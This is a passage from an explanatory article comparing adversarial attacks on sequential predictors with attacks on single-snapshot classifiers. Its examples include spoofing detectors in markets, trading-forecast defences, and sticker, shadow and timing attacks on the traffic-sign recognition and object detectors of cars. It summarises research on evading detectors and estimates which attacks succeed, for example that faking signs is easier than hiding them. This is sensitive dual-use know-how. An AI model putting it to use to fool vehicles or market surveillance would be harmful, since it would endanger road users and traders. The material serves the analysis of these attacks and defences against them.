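Spoofing is hard to detect in real time because honest traders also cancel orders, and market data doesn't include a trader's intentions. Prosecutors could infer Michael Coscia's intentions from months of records that linked every order to him, but a trading program usually receives anonymous orders and has a fraction of a second to respond.

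A detector also needs examples to learn from. Wang and Wellman, in *Market Manipulation*, used simulated markets because few real order streams have been labeled as manipulation. The known cases may be misleading, since they come from spoofers careless enough for regulators to catch.

Spoofing is probably rare, which makes the false-alarm problem worse. Suppose 1 in 10,000 traders' order streams involves spoofing, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the honest streams. Out of a million streams, it would catch 90 that involve spoofing and flag about 50,000 honest ones. Investigators would have to examine more than 500 alarms for each real case they found.

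### A contest between spoofer and detector

In 2020, Wang and Wellman at the University of Michigan studied what happens when a spoofer adapts. They simulated a trader who buys shares, places large buy orders just below the best bid to push the price up, and then sells. A neural network learned to tell this trader's orders from a market maker's.

A second network then rewrote the spoofer's orders to resemble the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. The researchers alternated between retraining the detector on the disguised orders and disguising the orders again. In the table, a manipulation effect of 1 means the price moved as much as it did under the original strategy.

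| Strategy | Profit | Manipulation effect | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 1 | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 0.50 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| Same trades without spoofing | 324 | 0 | – | – |

Each disguise almost completely fooled the previous detector, which supports the fifth premise, but also made the spoofing less effective. After the second disguise, the spoofer earned slightly less than someone who made the same trades honestly, though the difference could be due to chance. The disguised orders were also more likely to execute, so the spoofer took on more of the risk that an honest trader bears. As with illusory attacks, hiding was possible but had drawbacks, which in this case eventually removed the reason to attack.

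The cost might be lower for a real spoofer, because the second network was trained to preserve the original orders, not to make money, and a program trained for profit might have found better disguises. The detector's task was also easier than a regulator's, since it had to distinguish spoofing from only one kind of honest trading. It caught each disguise only after training on examples of it, which a regulator would first have to find.

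### Protecting the forecast instead

A trading firm only needs to know whether its own forecast is reliable, which doesn't require proving that anyone is spoofing. *RobustFTS*, from 2026, combines three defences for this purpose. It adds random noise to the input, with more noise when prices are volatile. It trains models on data altered in ways that could plausibly happen in a market. It also runs several kinds of model on the same data and raises an alarm when they disagree, because an attack designed for one kind may not work on another.

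With these defences, 73.2% of predictions withstood attack, up from 12.4%, while the error on normal data rose by only 2%. The tests covered six kinds of model and three families of attack, for forecasts within a day or for the next day. The detector caught 89.4% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a program making one forecast a minute would have about 20 false alarms in a 6.5-hour US trading day. That may be acceptable if the program skips those trades, but a high-frequency program making 100 forecasts a second would have five false alarms every second.

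The researchers did not study attackers who know about the defence, leaving them to future work. This gap is important because the alarm depends on the models disagreeing. If an attack makes every model give the same wrong answer, the alarm will not detect it. The false prices that Nehemya and colleagues designed for one neural network fooled others more than 90% of the time.

Regulators can take more time and see more. They can link orders to the people who placed them, combine records from several brokers and look for patterns over months. Wang and Wellman note that the Nasdaq exchange had announced an AI surveillance system by 2019, trained on historical data and known patterns of abuse. Michael Selig, chairman of the US futures regulator, has said the agency is building AI to police its markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Such systems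 may deter spoofers or help convict them, but they don't protect a trading program at the moment it reads a false order.

### Laws of motion and the lack of a law of prices

A driving detector can rely on physics. If a car can't change its speed by more than 10 metres per second each second, a tenth of a second from now it will be within 5 centimetres of where its present speed would take it. Sensor errors are often larger than that, so the detector has to allow a wider margin, but no genuine car will break the physical limit. An attacker who wants to move a false car several metres has to do it gradually, which gives the detector more frames to examine.

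Prices, unlike vehicles, have no physical limits on how they can move. The false tariff headline of April 2025 and the genuine announcement two days later both sent share prices up sharply, so a detector that rejected the first rise as impossible would also have rejected the second.

Some prices constrain each other. A share should cost about the same on two exchanges, because otherwise traders would buy it on the cheaper one and sell it on the other. A firm can use such relationships to check a suspicious price, but they hold only while traders are willing and able to make these trades. They failed during the crash of May 2010, when a few shares sold for one cent.

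Checking sensor data against the laws of physics can't detect every attack on an autonomous car. If a driver drifts towards the next lane to make the car brake, the movement is physically possible and every sensor reports it correctly. This is the closest driving equivalent of spoofing, in which the orders are also real, so a consistency check can't detect either one. However, the driver's next movements soon show whether the car's forecast was right, whereas a trader who sees a large order disappear may never find out whether it was a trick.

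## How the risk compares with that of single-snapshot classifiers

Using a history of inputs gives an attacker some opportunities and removes others. To find out whether it increases the overall risk, researchers would have to attack a sequential predictor and a single-snapshot classifier on the same task. Few studies have done this, and the answer depends heavily on the attacker's goal and on how researchers define a successful attack.

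### What a fair comparison requires

Four things should be the same for both models:

- The task. A network that labels traffic lights and one that forecasts share prices differ in too many ways for their error rates to show what a history contributes.
- The attacker's access. Comparing a white-box attack on one model with a black-box attack on the other would mostly measure the value of inside knowledge.
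- The budget. In the video attacks by Bin Jahlan and colleagues, for example, the more successful version also changed the video more.
- The measure of success, which should be what the whole system does, such as whether the car stops or the firm trades.

The attacker's budget, meaning how much they can change, is the hardest factor to match when comparing sequential predictors with single-snapshot classifiers. A hacker who alters ten frames makes ten times as many changes as one who alters a single frame, but a person who puts a sticker on a road sign makes only one change, however many times a camera photographs it.

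Many studies measure success poorly, because they report only the share of frames in which an attack works. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a sticker never hides a stop sign during the first half of a car's approach but always hides it during the second. The per-frame success rate is 50%, but the attack fails because a car that remembers the sign will still stop. A pattern that imitates a stop sign with the same per-frame results would succeed on every approach, because the car would remember the false sign too.

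### Stop signs seen from a moving car

In July 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported that a few stickers could make a neural network misread a stop sign. Earlier that month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered signs were little threat to a moving car, because its camera sees the sign from many distances and angles and the alteration works from only some of them. The car could therefore take a majority vote over recent frames.

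Lu and colleagues printed altered stop signs and photographed them. From half a metre away, a detector found 29% of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65% of unaltered signs. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in the rest.

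The evidence from Lu and colleagues was fairly weak. From 1.5 metres, the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too, and one attack on a separate sign classifier became stronger with distance. The researchers also used attacks that were not designed for a changing viewpoint, and they left open whether a better pattern could work from most distances.

That October, a follow-up stated its conclusion in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By December, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had made stop signs that fooled two standard detectors across whole image sequences, although this took large changes to the signs (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). More recent attacks are designed with a car's approach to the sign in mind. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*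 (2025), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues designed a shadow that changes size over the sequence of images a car would record.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on commercially available cars and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and did not reveal which car gave which result.

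The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign. The attacks were black-box, meaning the researchers designed each pattern on one of two public detectors and then tried it on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. Three attacks, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign gave 30 tests.

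In each test, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Two of the 30 attacks succeeded, a rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% on models the attacker had not used to design the pattern, an average of 51.6%. The attack with the 89.8% rate failed against every car. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked on all three drives.

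To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When the cars then drove past the sign's position, three of the four models still had it in memory in every trial, even after 60 seconds. An object tracker would typically have dropped it within three seconds. These cars apparently store the sign until they have passed its position.

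Wang and colleagues suggest this memory may be a major reason why so many attacks failed, but their results show it can't be the only one. The car that forgot signs within 20 seconds resisted all six attacks on it, while two attacks fooled a car with the long memory. Some patterns probably didn't work on the cars' software. A cleaner test would repeat the attacks on one car with its memory switched off, which would probably require the manufacturer's help.

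### Every segment or any segment

A memory for signs makes some attacks harder and others easier. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m segments, each long enough for the car to recognise and store what it sees. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed in every segment. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If p₁ is the chance of success in the first segment, p₂ in the second and so on, and the segments are independent, then:

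chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_m)

Wang and colleagues estimate that a sign is visible for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds. Since a one-second view was enough for the three cars to store the sign in memory, an approach contains at least two to five one-second segments. The table uses an assumed 50% chance of success in each segment.

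| Segments | Hiding succeeds | Faking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

A system that read the sign only once would have a 50% risk of being fooled, whether the attacker hid a real sign or faked one. With five segments and a memory, the car is much safer from hidden signs but much more vulnerable to false ones. A classifier that labelled every frame separately would also give the attacker several chances to fake a sign, but each mistake would affect only that frame.

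Wang and colleagues used these formulas to reassess earlier attacks. One white-box sticker attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It always worked at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, and they estimated a 6.6% chance that it would hide the sign for the whole approach. Another study proposed a hiding attack and a faking attack. The hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the faking attack.

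### When the segments are not independent

These estimates assume that success in one segment doesn't make success in the next more likely. But the same sticker, car and lighting affect the whole approach. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding in each segment on half of all approaches, perhaps because the light is favourable, and a 10% chance on the other half. The average chance per segment is still 50%, but the results for five segments change considerably.

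| Relationship between the five segments | Hiding succeeds | Faking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% chance on half of approaches, 10% on the rest | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| All succeed or all fail | 50% | 50% |

Faking remains at least as easy as hiding, but the gap shrinks as the segments become more alike.

The estimate of 6.6% is probably too low because the formula treats successive images as independent attempts, although images a twentieth of a second apart look almost identical. The estimate averages over cars that need anything from a twentieth of a second to a full second to store a sign. At 30 miles an hour, the formula gives about 15% for a car that needs a full second and practically zero for one that needs a twentieth, for which it counts about 45 independent attempts in the last 30 metres.

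There is some direct evidence that an attack's successes cluster in consecutive frames. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed misleading patterns on a bus shelter and a billboard in the CARLA simulator. Three driving models that combine images and language gave the unsafe answer in 73.5% to 76% of frames spaced half a second apart. The longest run of unsafe answers averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. If each frame had an independent 75% chance of an unsafe answer, the longest run in ten frames would average about five.

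Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop these attacks. The effect of a majority vote, which Lu and colleagues had proposed, depends on how often the attack works. If an attack has an independent 30% chance of success in each of five segments, a car that remembers any single sighting will accept a false sign 83% of the time and miss a real one 0.2% of the time. With a majority vote, both error rates are 16%. But if the attack has a 70% chance in each segment, the vote raises both error rates to 84%, compared with 70% for a single segment.

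### False signs on real cars

Tests on commercial cars support the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to a car. They drove cars from two leading brands past each pattern ten times. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false warning of children crossing on 97% of drives. This rate is far above the 6.67% for hiding signs, although the two studies used different patterns and may have used different cars.

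A single success also has to come early enough to affect what the system does. In a simulator, the new pattern made a car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while older patterns never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range, since the car recognised the older patterns only when it was too close for them to affect its decision.

### The same rule in a market

As a hypothetical trading example, suppose a firm's program reads the order book once a second and stops trading for the day if any of five readings suggests a crash. A spoofer has an independent 50% chance of changing the result of each reading. She has a 96.9% chance of shutting the program down, but only a 3.1% chance of keeping it trading through a real crash, because she would have to disguise all five readings.

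If she leaves one large order in the book for all five seconds, the readings will tend to succeed or fail together, and both chances will move towards 50%. Each extra second also makes the order more likely to execute.

### Changing only the history

Recent research on driving detectors comes closer to a controlled comparison. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) altered the appearance of a traffic cone so that detectors would miss it, then digitally inserted the cone into recorded drives. One target was BEVFormer, which combines images from several cameras into a view from above and carries a memory from frame to frame. In this white-box test, the current image always contained the altered cone, and the researchers changed only the cone in the earlier frames.

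| Cone in the earlier frames | Cones missed, out of 181 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 129 | 71.3% |
| Altered | 155 | 85.6% |

The detector therefore found 26 more cones when the earlier frames were genuine, but it still missed most of the cones. In practice, an altered cone at the roadside would usually appear in the earlier frames too, so the higher figure for missed cones is more realistic.

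Cui and colleagues also tested BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras with the current lidar scan and nine earlier ones. It missed 77.9% of the altered cones when they appeared only in the current scan and 82.3% when they appeared in every scan, a difference that could be due to chance. For unaltered cones, the history raised the detector's average confidence from 0.33 to 0.44. Under attack, confidence fell to 0.19 without the cone's history and 0.18 with it. The attack therefore removed the benefit of the history, but the detector did not do clearly worse with the history than without it.

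Neither test compared these detectors with versions that use no history. Two older studies did, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) used a patch that stayed the same over time. Under attack, the single-frame detector BEVDet scored 12.7 out of 100, while its multi-frame version scored 17.5. BEVFormer scored 30.3 without its memory and 35.0 with it. Some of this advantage may exist because history also improves accuracy when there is no attack.

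By contrast, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) attacked every input frame and found that BEVFormer scored slightly lower with its memory (about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than without it (about 0.16). According to the study, errors from successive attacked frames built up in the memory, whereas genuine earlier frames could soften an attack.

These results are compatible if a fixed patch loses some of its effect as the view changes, while a new attack on each frame does not. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) note in *SABER* that using several frames generally made detectors more robust to flat patterns, so they designed a solid object that stays in one place and looks consistent to every camera over time. The object made several detectors worse at finding nearby vehicles. Defenders can also use consistency over time. *RESBev* (2026) made detectors more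 robust by predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement, then using the prediction to repair corrupted information.

### Attacks on timing

A live stream also allows attacks that have no equivalent for a stored image, such as delaying some camera frames. *STA* (2026) compared collisions under an attack that altered the timing of a driving program's inputs with collisions under one that altered their content. The table shows the collision rates for three programs that learned to drive by trial and error.

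| Driving program | Timing attack | Attack on content |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.6% | 16.8% |
| SAC | 18.2% | 16.8% |
| DARRL | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Against PPO, the timing attack was more than twice as effective as altering the content and used fewer interventions, averaging about 24 compared with 29. Against DARRL, altering the content worked better. PPO would therefore look much safer than DARRL in a test that only altered content, but much more dangerous in one that only disrupted timing.
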